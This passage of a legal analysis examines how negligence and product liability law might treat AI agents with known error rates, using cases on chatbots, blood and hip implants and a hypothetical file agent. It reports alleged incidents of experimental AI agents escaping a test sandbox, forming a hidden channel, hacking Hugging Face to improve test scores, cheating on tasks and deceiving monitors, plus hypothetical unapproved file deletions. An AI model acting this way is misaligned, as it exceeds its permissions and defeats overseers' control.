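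Austin Litle and colleagues apply this duty to legal research tools. They argue that a vendor has not adequately warned lawyers if it knows how often its product invents material and still markets it as reliable. A lawyer who fails to check the output is also at fault, but in their view that reduces the vendor's liability and does not remove it. The argument fits the file agent well. If the developer has measured 1 unapproved deletion in 20,000 runs but describes the permission setting as dependable on its website, the customer knows less about the error rate than the developer does and has no easy way to find it out.

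The customer still has to prove that a warning would have made a difference. Many people would read "1 in 20,000" and buy the agent anyway. A customer who would have bought it but started making nightly backups because of the warning has a much better case, since the backups would have saved the files. Some American courts presume that people follow adequate warnings, so the seller must show that this customer would have ignored one.

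The duty to warn can continue after the sale. Section 10 of the Restatement requires a later warning when a reasonable seller would give one, taking into account how serious the risk is and whether the seller can identify and reach the people in danger. A carmaker may struggle to find the third owner of an old truck, but an AI developer has its customers' email addresses and often their logs. It therefore has little excuse for not warning them if it discovers that one kind of set-up produces most of the deletions.

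Publishing the error rate also creates evidence that the developer foresaw the harm. Under ALI's comments on section 2, a seller must adopt a safer design, where one is reasonably available, rather than rely on a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place.

The Texas Supreme Court applied that rule in Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez (1998). Roberto Martinez, a mechanic, was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel when the tyre exploded and injured him. The tyre had a label warning mechanics never to do this, with a picture of a worker being thrown into the air. The court still upheld the finding that the tyre was defective, because competitors were using a stronger design that would have prevented the explosion. A better tyre protects people even when they miss or forget a clear warning.

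The same reasoning applies to a notice about unapproved deletions, but not to one about wrong answers to factual questions. No developer knows how to eliminate wrong answers, so a court has to decide how much weight to give a warning and reasonable effort.

### The campus that did not exist

A Chinese court considered this question in January 2026. *Can you sue AI for lying?* (Li, 2026) reports that in June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about a Chinese university and received details of a campus that did not exist. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, describes the error as an incorrect campus address. When the user objected, the chatbot repeated the claim, promised to pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information proved false, and suggested that the user sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there, naming the company that had developed and operated the chatbot as the defendant.

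The court dismissed the claims. It held that the promise did not bind the company, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot act as a company's agent or representative. The promise was the model's output and did not express the company's intention to pay.

The court also classified generative AI as a service, so the strict liability in China's Product Quality Law did not apply. The user therefore had to show that the company was at fault, and a wrong answer did not prove fault. Neither side appealed, and the judgment is final.

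A *Workers' Daily* commentary that Li reprints lists the precautions that satisfied the court. The company had completed the registration and safety assessment that China requires for language models. It had taken the measures necessary "under current technical conditions" to keep its content accurate, and had met its duties to inform users and explain the service to them. In her survey of Chinese cases, Liang finds that companies have successfully defended themselves by using filters, repeated, conspicuous warnings, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up documents for the model to use in its answer. She describes the courts as strict about illegal content and transparency but pragmatic about accuracy.

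The commentary defends this approach by arguing that frequent penalties for false answers could stifle a technology that is still developing quickly. That concern is reasonable when nobody can build a chatbot that never gives false answers. But a test based on current technical conditions sets no maximum error rate, so a chatbot that was wrong a third of the time could pass if its competitors were no better.

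The ruling would help the file agent's developer less, because someone choosing a university can look up its campuses before applying, while the owner of a deleted file learns of the mistake only after the file is gone. Permission checks are also possible with current technology, so a court asking whether the developer had taken the necessary measures would probably find that it had not.

### Disclaimers in Georgia and an airline's chatbot

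In Walters v. OpenAI (2025), a Georgia trial judge also gave weight to a developer's precautions and warnings. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The summary falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun rights organisation. Riehl soon found that this was untrue and published nothing. Walters sued for defamation, and the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

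Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI failed partly because Riehl, the ChatGPT user who read the statement, could not reasonably have taken it as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the link he gave it, OpenAI had warned users that outputs might be wrong, and he had seen ChatGPT make things up before. Walters also hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent, since the company had worked to reduce errors and he had not identified what a reasonable developer would have done differently.

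Walters argued, in effect, that OpenAI was at fault for offering ChatGPT at all when it knew that some outputs would be false. The judge answered that this would amount to strict liability. That answer is correct but incomplete. Knowing an error rate makes the next error foreseeable, but the claimant still has to identify a precaution that the defendant should have taken. This is hard when the error is a false sentence about a stranger, but a customer can name several precautions when the error is an unapproved deletion.

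OpenAI was also fortunate that Riehl did not believe the summary. If he had believed it and published it, the disclaimers on his screen would not have warned his own readers.

In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt believed this, but it was wrong, and a page that the chatbot linked to gave the correct rule. The airline argued before a small claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was accurate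 and another wasn't, and awarded about C$650 in damages.

The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked, so a low error rate was never part of its defence. It isn't clear that a low error rate would have helped, because giving the chatbot the fare rules to quote would have cost Air Canada very little.

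The difference between these cases comes mostly from what each company offered. OpenAI and the Chinese company ran general-purpose chatbots with warnings, and neither had special knowledge of Walters or of university campuses. Air Canada used a chatbot to tell customers about its own fares, which it knew better than anyone. A deployer that uses a model to provide information on its behalf about a narrow subject will find it harder to use the model's general unreliability as a defense.

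### California's AB 316

Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions would now fail in California. Since 1 January 2026, a state law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed a claimant from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

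The law does not affect other defences. A defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, or show that somebody else was partly to blame. The claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground of liability.

How a defendant words its case matters a great deal when the model is stochastic. The law permits a developer to show that it reduced the violation rate as far as reasonable care allowed, because this is evidence about its own conduct. But if the developer attributes a deletion to an unlucky draw that nobody chose, it is making the forbidden argument in statistical terms.

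### The suits over the Hugging Face intrusion

AB 316 matters most in cases about agents that act outside their instructions, and the largest of these began in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Agents escaped and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on 21 July.

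Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued in September. California and a group of other nonprofits followed in November. All three cases are at an early stage in San Francisco Superior Court.

| Date filed (2026) | Plaintiffs | Defendants | Legal theories | What the plaintiffs want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | LASST | OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation | Unfair Competition Law, relying partly on the state's computer crime statute | An injunction, but no damages |
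| 12 November | Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX AI companies | Unfair Competition Law | An injunction |
| 16 November | The state of California | OpenAI | Public nuisance and Unfair Competition Law | Changed business practices, surrender of profits, civil penalties |

LASST alleges that OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers, or automatic filters, that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk hacking. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) summarises allegations that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and about 700 of them joined the attack to look for data that would improve their test scores. If those figures are right, more than half of the agents in the channel took part, so the behaviour was common under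 those conditions and an argument about rare bad samples would not apply.

The computer crime statute covers people who "knowingly" access a system without permission. AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming the agents, but it doesn't prove what the company's staff knew. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). LASST's best evidence is the order of events in the complaint, as Bot Mutiny recounts it. OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents soon rebuilt their channel and broke into Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July.

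OpenAI could reply that knowing its agents had misbehaved inside the company is different from knowing they would attack someone else. That might be a good answer under the statute, but it would be much weaker in a negligence claim, because the second escape was the same kind of event as the first, which the company had already seen. OpenAI called the intrusion a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

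Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, is not a party. LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time it diverted to briefing regulators and the public. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar basis in California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023), which makes LASST's argument more plausible.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI after a formal investigation that included a subpoena, announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. Boone quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI's models "fail to follow instructions", cheat on tasks and try to deceive monitors. Bonta also alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California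 sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Without the total number of runs, that count can't show how often the agents go wrong. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as health or safety. In County of Santa Clara v. Atlantic Richfield (2006), a case about lead paint, a California appeal court explained that such a claim rests on conduct that helped create a hazard and does not require a defective product. The state can therefore win without proving that any output was defective. It can also ask a court to prevent future harm, which suits a risk that recurs at an unknown rate.

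The nonprofits make the broadest case. They allege in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* that the companies know their systems "do not consistently act in accordance with their intentions" and have no reliable way to control them. The first allegation is true of every current language model, and the companies have published much of the evidence themselves. If that alone were enough, selling any stochastic model would be unlawful, and the Georgia judge rejected much the same argument in *Walters*. The plaintiffs have a better chance with the second allegation, combined with the size of the possible harm, because a reasonable person who can't control a very dangerous activity may have a duty to stop it until they can.

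### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

English courts have yet to decide many of these questions, so the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert group backed by the Ministry of Justice, tried to predict their answers. Its final statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden et al., July 2026), covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. The statement is not binding (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). It concluded that English law could largely cope without special rules for AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026).

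According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UKJT defines AI by its autonomy and associates autonomy with difficulties such as an unpredictable relationship between inputs and outputs. The UKJT expects contracts to settle most disputes and negligence to govern most of the rest.

In one of its examples, a radiologist who uses an AI tool to read scans owes the patient the same duty of care as one who doesn't. The tool's developer may also owe a duty if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, would be hard for radiologists to spot, and would cause harm. A developer that has measured the file agent's violation rate is in a similar position, since the user can't spot an unapproved deletion until it has happened.

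The UKJT thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty over uses that it could not foresee or that others failed to test properly. This offers less protection to a developer that advertises its model for building agents, because deleting files is an ordinary task for an agent and so easier to foresee.

The type of loss is a harder obstacle for the file agent's customer. For purely economic harm, English law generally requires a special relationship in which the defendant took on responsibility to the claimant, as Bristows' *Can AI be sued?* explains in its account of the UKJT's earlier draft. Lost files may or may not count as more than economic harm, but a car rental business that loses bookings because of someone else's agent has almost certainly suffered only economic harm.

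The UKJT's view on chatbots is close to the pattern in Walters and Moffatt. A court is likely to treat a chatbot's statements as the company's own if the company presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. It is less likely to do so if the company clearly labels the output as AI-generated and warns that nobody has reviewed it.

The UKJT also says that if a defendant failed to keep records, a court can draw inferences against it or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. Experts can run simulations with different inputs or safeguards to show what would probably have happened.

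Commentators differ on how the UKJT sees highly autonomous systems. Out-Law News' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system does without human input. A&O Shearman reports that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless the law develops. Both could be right, because as users do less, there is less reason to blame them, but it also gets harder to show which of the developer's choices was careless.

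### When everyone took care

Suppose the file agent's developer trained and tested the model well, published the violation rate and supplied a permission check. The deployer installed the check, and the customer made nightly backups. The model then issues an unapproved delete command, the check fails, and the customer loses a day's work. Nobody was careless, so negligence law leaves the loss with the customer. Critics call this a gap. The UKJT accepts that if people who develop or deploy AI are not at fault, they will generally not be liable to those they have no contract with.

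Negligence law leaves a small gap for the file agent. With a good permission check, an unapproved deletion might get through only once in 20 million runs. Without one, nearly all unapproved deletions happen because somebody left out an easy precaution, and negligence law can cover those. The gap is much wider for errors that no easy precaution prevents, such as the one the Hangzhou user encountered.

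Carelessness that nobody can prove may leave more people without compensation than true accidents do. The logs may be gone, or the model, the agent and the storage may come from separate companies that blame each other. The House of Lords dealt with a similar problem in Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services (2002), in which workers with an asbestos cancer could not show which employer's dust had caused it. It held that materially increasing the risk was enough to make each employer liable. English courts have limited this exception to personal injury, though A&O Shearman notes that some people want to extend it.

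Negligence law has another weakness, which the economist Steven Shavell identified in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). It encourages people to be careful, but doesn't discourage them from doing too much of something that stays risky even when they are careful. A careful developer pays nothing for the remaining accidents, whether it sells a million runs or a billion. If one run in 20 million causes a deletion and each deletion costs $4,000, a billion runs would cause about $200,000 of losses. A developer that had to pay for those losses could add a fiftieth of a cent to the price of each run without anyone noticing, while an unusually large loss might ruin a single customer.

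Defenders of negligence can reply that every useful activity causes some accidents that are nobody's fault, and that Bessie Stone, who was hit by a ball from a cricket ground, lost her case. Customers can insure themselves, and they have more reason to keep backups if they bear the loss. But an AI developer earns money from every run, whereas a cricket club earns nothing from stray balls. Insurance and backups are also little use to a stranger who never chose to use the agent.

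English law already closes the gap in some relationships. A hospital's duty to keep its patients safe is non-delegable, so it can't escape the duty by handing the work to someone else. In the UKJT's example, a National Health Service trust uses another company's diagnostic tool. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust could be liable even though it took every reasonable step, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the UKJT added to its analysis of these duties after consultation. An ordinary software customer has no such relationship. Strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 won't usually help either, because the UKJT reads the Act as covering AI in a physical product but generally not software supplied on its own or as a service.

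## The safety the public is entitled to expect

European product liability law has one test of defect for every kind of product. It comes from a 1985 directive, which followed years of debate prompted by thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. The UK implemented the directive through the Consumer Protection Act 1987 and kept the Act after leaving the European Union. In the EU, a new directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

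A claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not fault. Under section 3 of the UK Act, a product has a defect if its safety is not "such as persons generally are entitled to expect". The court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's marketing, its warnings, its reasonably expected uses and the date the producer supplied it. A product does not become defective merely because a safer one appears later.

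The file agent's customer would struggle to show that the Act applies, so a court might never reach this test. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reads the Act as generally not covering software supplied on its own. The Act also covers damage to property only if the property was for private use, which excludes a company's documents. It would apply more naturally to a home storage device with the file agent built in, if the agent managed a family's photographs and deleted some without asking in 1 run in 20,000. Even then, a court would have to accept that photographs stored as data are property.

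### Entitled and actual expectations

The judge sets the standard as a matter of law, without having to survey anyone's opinions. In *A and Others v National Blood Authority and Others*, Burton (2001) explained that the standard can be higher or lower than what the public actually expects. The public may have no actual expectation of a new product.

People may expect a level of safety that they aren't entitled to expect. Hickinbottom (2016) gives an example in *Wilkes v DePuy International Limited*. A surgeon warns a patient that a spinal operation carries a 1% risk of paralysis. The patient probably doesn't expect to be paralysed, but isn't entitled to expect that it won't happen, because the risk was known and the surgeon disclosed it.

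The High Court considered a product with a well-known failure rate in Richardson v LRC Products (2000), in which a woman became pregnant after a condom broke. The judge accepted that users expect a condom not to fail, but rejected her claim. The makers had never said their condoms always worked, and nobody supposes that any contraceptive does. Burton later criticised the judgment for describing what users expected without properly addressing what they were entitled to expect.

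Someone who switches on "ask before deleting" probably expects the device to ask every time. Whether they are entitled to expect that is a separate question, and the statute gives a judge little help in answering it. Hickinbottom quotes the legal scholar Jane Stapleton's complaint that the statute's definition of defect is circular, because what a person is entitled to expect is what the definition should settle.

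### Hepatitis C in donated blood

The claimants in A v National Blood Authority were 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products since March 1988. Specialists had known since at least the 1970s that some donated blood carried an unidentified form of hepatitis, and they thought 1% to 3% of British blood was infected. Scientists identified the virus only in 1988. Details of the first screening test appeared in 1989, and England and Wales began routine screening in September 1991. The claimants did not accuse the blood authorities of negligence.

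Each bag came from a single donor, and a patient having a serious operation could need many bags. At an infection rate of 1%, someone who received ten had a 9.6% chance of getting at least one infected bag. A customer of the file agent has almost the same chance, 9.5%, of losing a file in 2,000 runs.

The authorities argued that nobody is entitled to expect the impossible. They said doctors knew about the risk and no test could remove it, so the public could expect only that the blood service would take every reasonable precaution. Burton disagreed and held that the infected blood was defective. He reasoned that patients were entitled to expect clean blood and had not agreed to "a form of Russian roulette". The public had never accepted the risk, because doctors rarely mentioned it unless a patient asked.

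He classed the infected bags as non-standard products because about 99 bags in 100 were clean. A standard product is made and performs as its producer intended, while a non-standard one differs from the rest of the series in a way that causes the harm. This classification meant he did not have to decide whether the infection was a manufacturing defect or a design defect, a question American lawyers would have disputed.

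The authorities objected that all blood carried the same risk, so an infected bag was no different in kind from a clean one. Burton found this argument "very philosophical". It would apply equally to a tyre that bursts because of a one-in-a-million weakness in the rubber, since every tyre carried that risk. The relevant question is whether using the particular bag a patient receives causes harm.

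He also ruled that a court must ignore whether the producer could have avoided the problem, and gave three main reasons. First, the directive was supposed to spare injured people an argument about the producer's conduct, but he had just heard some twenty days of evidence about which tests the authorities could have introduced and when. In his view, that amounted to an inquiry into fault. Second, the drafters of the directive had rejected proposals to copy the American method of weighing a product's risks against its usefulness. Third, the directive already contains a narrow defence for undiscoverable defects, which the producer has to prove. If unavoidability could stop a product from being defective, producers would have a much broader defence and wouldn't have to prove it.

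A court could still consider whether the public knew and accepted that some of the products were bad. This would require publicity and probably express warnings, but even those might not be enough, because the directive does not let producers exclude their liability.

### The mineral water bottle

Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reached a similar result in May 1995, in a case where a bottle of mineral water exploded and injured someone because of a hairline crack in the glass. The company's factory used the latest technology and checked its bottles in seven ways, but had missed the crack. According to the translation that Burton quotes, the judges held that consumers expect a bottle to have no damage, even microscopic, that might make it explode. The fact that nobody could detect and repair every crack "does not alter the consumer's expectations".

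German lawyers call such a product an *Ausreisser*, a runaway or outlier. The blood authorities accepted that the bottle decision was correct but argued that their case was different, because a cracked bottle has a flaw that other bottles don't, whereas the risk of infection is inherent in blood as a raw material. Burton did not accept that all blood was equally defective, and thought his conclusions were consistent with the German decision.

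### The development-risk defence

Under Article 7(e) of the directive, a producer can escape liability for a defective product by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when it supplied the product. This development-risk defence is meant to prevent liability for unknowable dangers from discouraging innovation. Member states could leave it out of their laws, as Luxembourg and Finland did.

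The relevant knowledge is the most advanced in the world, not just what the producer or its industry knew. The EU's Court of Justice added in Commission v United Kingdom (1997) that the knowledge must have been accessible. One of the court's advisers gave the example of a discovery published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European manufacturer could not be expected to find.

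Both the bottler and the blood authorities argued that the defence covered them, since no available test could have identified the particular defective bottle or bag. That argument holds if "the defect" means the crack in one bottle, which nobody could have discovered, but not if it means the tendency of some bottles to have cracks, which everyone in the industry knew about.

The courts in both cases chose the second meaning. The German judges held that the danger of refillable bottles containing fizzy drinks had long been known, so an unavoidable crack was not a development risk. Burton reasoned that a producer who knows about a danger and keeps selling does so at its own risk, and can insure against it. A non-standard product can therefore qualify for the defence only until the problem behind it becomes known.

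A lower court in Amsterdam had taken the other view in 1999. A patient had caught HIV from screened blood because the donor had been infected too recently for the test to detect the virus. The supplier put the chance of this at one in a million. The court held that the public was entitled to expect blood entirely free of HIV, because the remaining risk was not general knowledge. But it allowed the development-risk defence, since no practical screening test could have found the virus. Burton doubted whether anyone had argued the point about known risks in that case. An Australian court also rejected a claim over oysters contaminated with hepatitis A, because no method could reveal the virus in the oysters on sale. However, the Australian statute was worded more favourably to the supplier.

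### A broken hip stem

Fifteen years after the blood case, the High Court considered a product that hardly ever failed. Anthony Wilkes, a builder and plumber, received an artificial hip in January 2007. Three years later, as he was walking out of his kitchen, the steel stem that held the joint in his thigh bone broke at the neck.

DePuy, the manufacturer, had sold nearly 133,000 stems of this type, which it called the C-Stem. Hickinbottom set out the number of reported fractures, including Wilkes's own:

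| | Stems sold | Fractures anywhere | Fractures at the neck |
|---|---|---|---|
| All versions | About 133,000 | 26 (1 in 5,100) | 6 (1 in 22,000) |
| The version and size Wilkes had | 10,275 | 4 (1 in 2,600) | 2 (1 in 5,100) |

(The judgment gives the overall rate as 0.195%, but 26 in 133,000 is 0.0195%.) Wilkes's version apparently broke at the neck about four times as often as the average, but there were only six such fractures in total, so the difference could easily be luck. If the six had been spread at random across all the stems sold, that version would still have had a 7% chance of two or more.

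Wilkes's expert blamed a screw thread cut into the neck, which concentrated stress at the bottom of its grooves. The thread was there for patients with a ceramic ball on top of the stem, but Wilkes had a metal one. The expert suggested a thicker neck, a gentler groove or another way of forming the thread. DePuy's expert replied that a thicker stem could mean removing more bone. A single stem that fitted both kinds of ball also prevented surgeons from putting a ceramic ball on a smooth neck, where it could shatter.

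Hickinbottom held that the stem was not defective. No effective medical product is completely safe, so the court had to balance its risks against its benefits. The stem had satisfied the regulators and passed tests more demanding than the official standard. The instructions to surgeons listed fatigue failure of the stem among the most common complications. The low fracture rate also counted against the theory that the thread was dangerously weak, because a stem working so close to its limit should have broken far more often.

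The judgment departs from the blood case in two ways. Hickinbottom thought it "unnecessary and undesirable" to sort products into standard and non-standard, although a product's failure to match its maker's specification could still be relevant. He also thought that how easily a producer could have avoided a risk may be relevant. His example came from an earlier case about hot drinks at McDonald's. The restaurant could have prevented scalds by serving coffee cold, but customers want hot coffee and know that it can burn them. If a court refused to consider what would be lost by avoiding a risk, it could hardly explain why hot coffee is not defective.

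This approach is more flexible than Burton's but makes results harder to predict. *One Step Forward and Two Steps Back in Product Liability* (2017) criticizes *Wilkes* for rejecting much of the earlier framework while giving little guidance on when a product is defective.

### Metal hips and abnormal risk

A much larger case about hip implants followed, *Gee & Ors v Depuy International Ltd* (Andrews, 2018). The 312 claimants had received DePuy implants in which a metal ball moved against a metal lining. They said that metal particles had damaged the surrounding tissue and made further surgery necessary.

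The claimants mainly argued that the defect was the implant's tendency to shed metal to which some patients react badly. Andrews rejected this argument because every artificial hip sheds particles and eventually wears out. If that tendency were a defect, every hip of this type would be defective, however well designed. A product falls below the standard only if something raises its risk to an abnormal level, and the defect is whatever raises it.

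The claimants argued in the alternative that DePuy's implant was abnormally risky. They had to show that it was materially more likely to fail within ten years than a comparable implant available in 2002, when DePuy's came on the market. The court judged the implant by the safety people were entitled to expect in 2002, but could use later evidence of its performance. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Colin Gee and others -v- Depuy International Limited* (2018) records that, after a four-month trial, the judge was unable to conclude that the risk was materially greater, so DePuy was not liable.

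Comparing raw failure rates can be misleading. Andrews considered whether the metal hips had gone to more active patients, whether a few surgeons with unusually poor results had distorted the figures, and whether doctors were monitoring metal hips more closely than others. Closer monitoring leads to more repeat operations even if the implants are equally good.

The UK Supreme Court rejected another claim about a metal hip in Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics (2022), again because the statistics did not prove that the implant was less safe than the alternatives. A claimant in the UK is now unlikely to win by showing only that a product sometimes fails.

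### Pacemakers that might fail

In the Boston Scientific case, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2015, German health insurers wanted the company to pay for operations to replace heart devices. Reuters' *EU court rules Boston Scientific must pay pacemaker replacement surgery* (2015) reports that the company had told doctors in 2005 that a seal in some pacemakers might gradually degrade and drain the battery early. The company recommended that doctors consider replacing the devices. Courthouse News reported that nobody tested the patients' original pacemakers before they were destroyed, so nobody could prove that any of them had a bad seal.

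The court held that this didn't matter, because patients with pacemakers are so vulnerable that they are entitled to an especially high level of safety. If devices in a group or production series have a potential defect, a court can therefore classify all of them as defective without proof that a particular one is, as A&L Goodbody's *European Court ruling extends liability of manufacturers for defective medical devices* explains. The company must also pay for replacement if that is necessary to restore the safety patients are entitled to expect.

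Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 pacemaker in 100 from a certain batch will stop working early, compared with 1 in 2,000 normally. Of every 100 patients with a pacemaker from the batch, 99 have one that will not fail early. But all 100 face twenty times the normal risk, and none of them can safely wait to find out whether theirs will fail. It makes sense to treat the risk as the lack of safety when a failure could kill.

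This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the blood case, in which Burton refused to treat every bag as defective merely because every bag carried a risk. The results are easier to reconcile. Burton was deciding whether people who had received infected blood could recover damages, and they could under either approach. The pacemaker patients needed the broader approach because their devices had not failed.

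Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends. Melnitchouk, Pearl and McAdams (2015) read it as limited to life-sustaining devices with a raised risk of early failure, but noted that national courts might apply it more widely. Andrews also took a narrow view, pointing out that the EU judges had not needed to define a defect because the company had accepted that there was one.

### A deletion as an infected bag of blood

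Courts do not decide these cases on the failure rate alone. The Amsterdam court found blood defective at a risk of one in a million, while the English court found no defect in a hip stem that broke at a rate of about 1 in 5,100. The file agent's rate of 1 in 20,000 is between the two, so whether it counts as defective depends on which product it resembles.

If each run is like a bag of blood, then on Burton's approach the developer would have to pay for every unapproved deletion, and evidence of excellent training would be irrelevant. Nearly all runs are harmless, so a run that ends in an unapproved deletion is non-standard. The developer knows how often these deletions happen, the owner of the photographs probably doesn't, and nobody can tell beforehand which run will go wrong.

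The developer would reply that people know more about AI errors than patients in 1988 knew about hepatitis. But the public would have to know and accept the particular risk that caused the harm. Here that risk is the failure of a permission setting, so knowing that chatbots make factual mistakes would not be enough. An express warning that stated the failure rate would strengthen the developer's argument, but the argument might still fail.

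The comparison between infected blood and the file agent fails because only some bags were infected when they left the blood centre, whereas every copy of the agent is the same. Burton would have a court compare the product with others in its series and treat it as standard if they all share the harmful characteristic. By that method the agent is a standard product, even though its deletions are rare. When the authorities argued that every bag of blood carried the same risk, Burton dismissed the argument as philosophical, but it is literally true of the agent.

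The owner of the photographs could still win by comparing the file agent with other products on the market. If rival products hold every deletion until the user approves it, the file agent looks unsafe by comparison. If none does, Burton's rule about avoidability works against the owner, because he applied it to both sides. The rule helped patients when nobody could screen the blood, but here it would prevent the owner from arguing that a permission check would have been easy to add. A consumer who wants to argue that the producer could have made a safer product has to do so in a negligence claim.

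### Each copy as an implant

The hip implant cases are a closer match for stochastic models, because each stem was made as designed and nobody could predict which patient's would break. The C-Stem ruling might also help a developer. The stem broke at the neck in 1 case in 22,000, which is almost the same as the file agent's violation rate, and the court held that it was not defective.

But the hip figure is a share of patients, each of whom may have taken millions of steps, whereas the agent's figure is a share of runs. An owner whose device makes 2,000 runs has a 9.5% chance of at least one unapproved deletion, which is about 2,000 times the share of stems that broke at the neck. A deletion usually does much less harm than a broken stem, since most people would rather lose some photographs than have another hip operation.

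The reasoning in *Wilkes* could also help the owner. DePuy won partly because Wilkes's expert had not considered the possible drawbacks of the proposed changes to the stem. A permission check would add little inconvenience, since the device was supposed to ask before deleting anyway. When a court can consider how easily the producer could have avoided a risk, the missing check is one of the owner's best arguments.

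Under *Gee*, the owner would have to show that the risk is abnormal, which depends on what the file agent is compared with. It may be unusually reliable next to other AI agents that rely on written instructions alone, but it is plainly worse than ordinary photo software, which is programmed to ask before deleting. The developer would say that only another AI agent is a fair comparison, since ordinary software can't sort photographs from a vague request. The owner could answer that the complaint is about the deleting, which ordinary software does safely, and not about the sorting.

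The analogy with implants is weakest here. Andrews stressed that a metal hip cannot do its job without shedding some metal, but an agent can sort photographs without deleting any of them unasked, even if the language model inside it can't be made to follow instructions every time. Patients also get implants through surgeons, who read the manufacturer's warnings and choose a suitable product. A company's IT department might do the same when it sets up an agent, but a family that buys a storage device in a shop has no such adviser.

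Uneven monitoring would distort comparisons between agents, as it does between hip implants. A developer that checks every log will find more violations than one that waits for complaints, so its agent will look worse. A court would need figures collected in the same way for both products, which an owner would currently struggle to obtain.

### Each copy as a suspect pacemaker

Under *Boston Scientific*, the owner doesn't have to explain why one run went wrong if the file agent's risk of deletion is abnormal, because every copy is then defective from the start. This conclusion is easier to reach for software than for pacemakers, since all copies of the agent have the same risk, while most pacemakers in a suspect group may have good seals.

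The ruling would do little for owners who haven't yet lost anything. The pacemaker patients needed surgery, which the court treated as damage caused by personal injury. Switching to a different agent injures nobody, and the directive does not cover the cost of replacing the defective product itself. An owner may also be able to make the agent safe by turning off its ability to delete files. A court probably wouldn't protect photographs as strongly as a patient's heart, though it might treat an agent that controlled a patient's medication differently.

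Suppose the deletions cluster, so that the agent deletes without asking in 1 run in 100 for one owner in 200 and never for the rest. The unlucky owners have the same software as everyone else but organise and label their photographs differently. That makes them more like the patients in *Gee*, some of whom had immune systems that reacted to the metal, than the patients with suspect pacemakers, who belonged to a group with an abnormal risk because of how the company had made their devices. The comparison with *Gee* isn't exact, because surgeons could not identify the vulnerable patients in advance, whereas a developer might be able to identify the vulnerable set-ups from its logs and warn their owners.

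It would also be unclear whether the development-risk defence covers such a cluster. A developer that knows its agent sometimes deletes files without asking can't use the defence for deletions at the usual rate, just as the bottler could not use it for cracks. But if nobody knew that a certain way of naming folders raised the rate to 1 in 100, the two English approaches could lead to different results. Burton's reasoning suggests that the defect is the tendency to delete without asking, which was already known, so the defence would still fail. On Andrews's approach, the defect is whatever makes the risk abnormal, so the developer could argue that the danger was new and undiscoverable.

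The developer would still have to prove that the danger was undiscoverable, not just undiscovered. Anyone who ran the agent 300 times on folders named that way would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion. The developer's best answer is that people can name folders in endless ways, and that nothing known at the time pointed to this one. If a court accepted that, the defence would cover the copies already sold, but not those the developer supplied after the pattern became known.

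## The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive and the proposals beyond it

Much of the photo owner's difficulty comes from a law written for physical goods. Its replacement, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), keeps strict liability and the test of entitled expectations. It also covers software and deleted data, and makes some defects easier to prove.

### Software as a product

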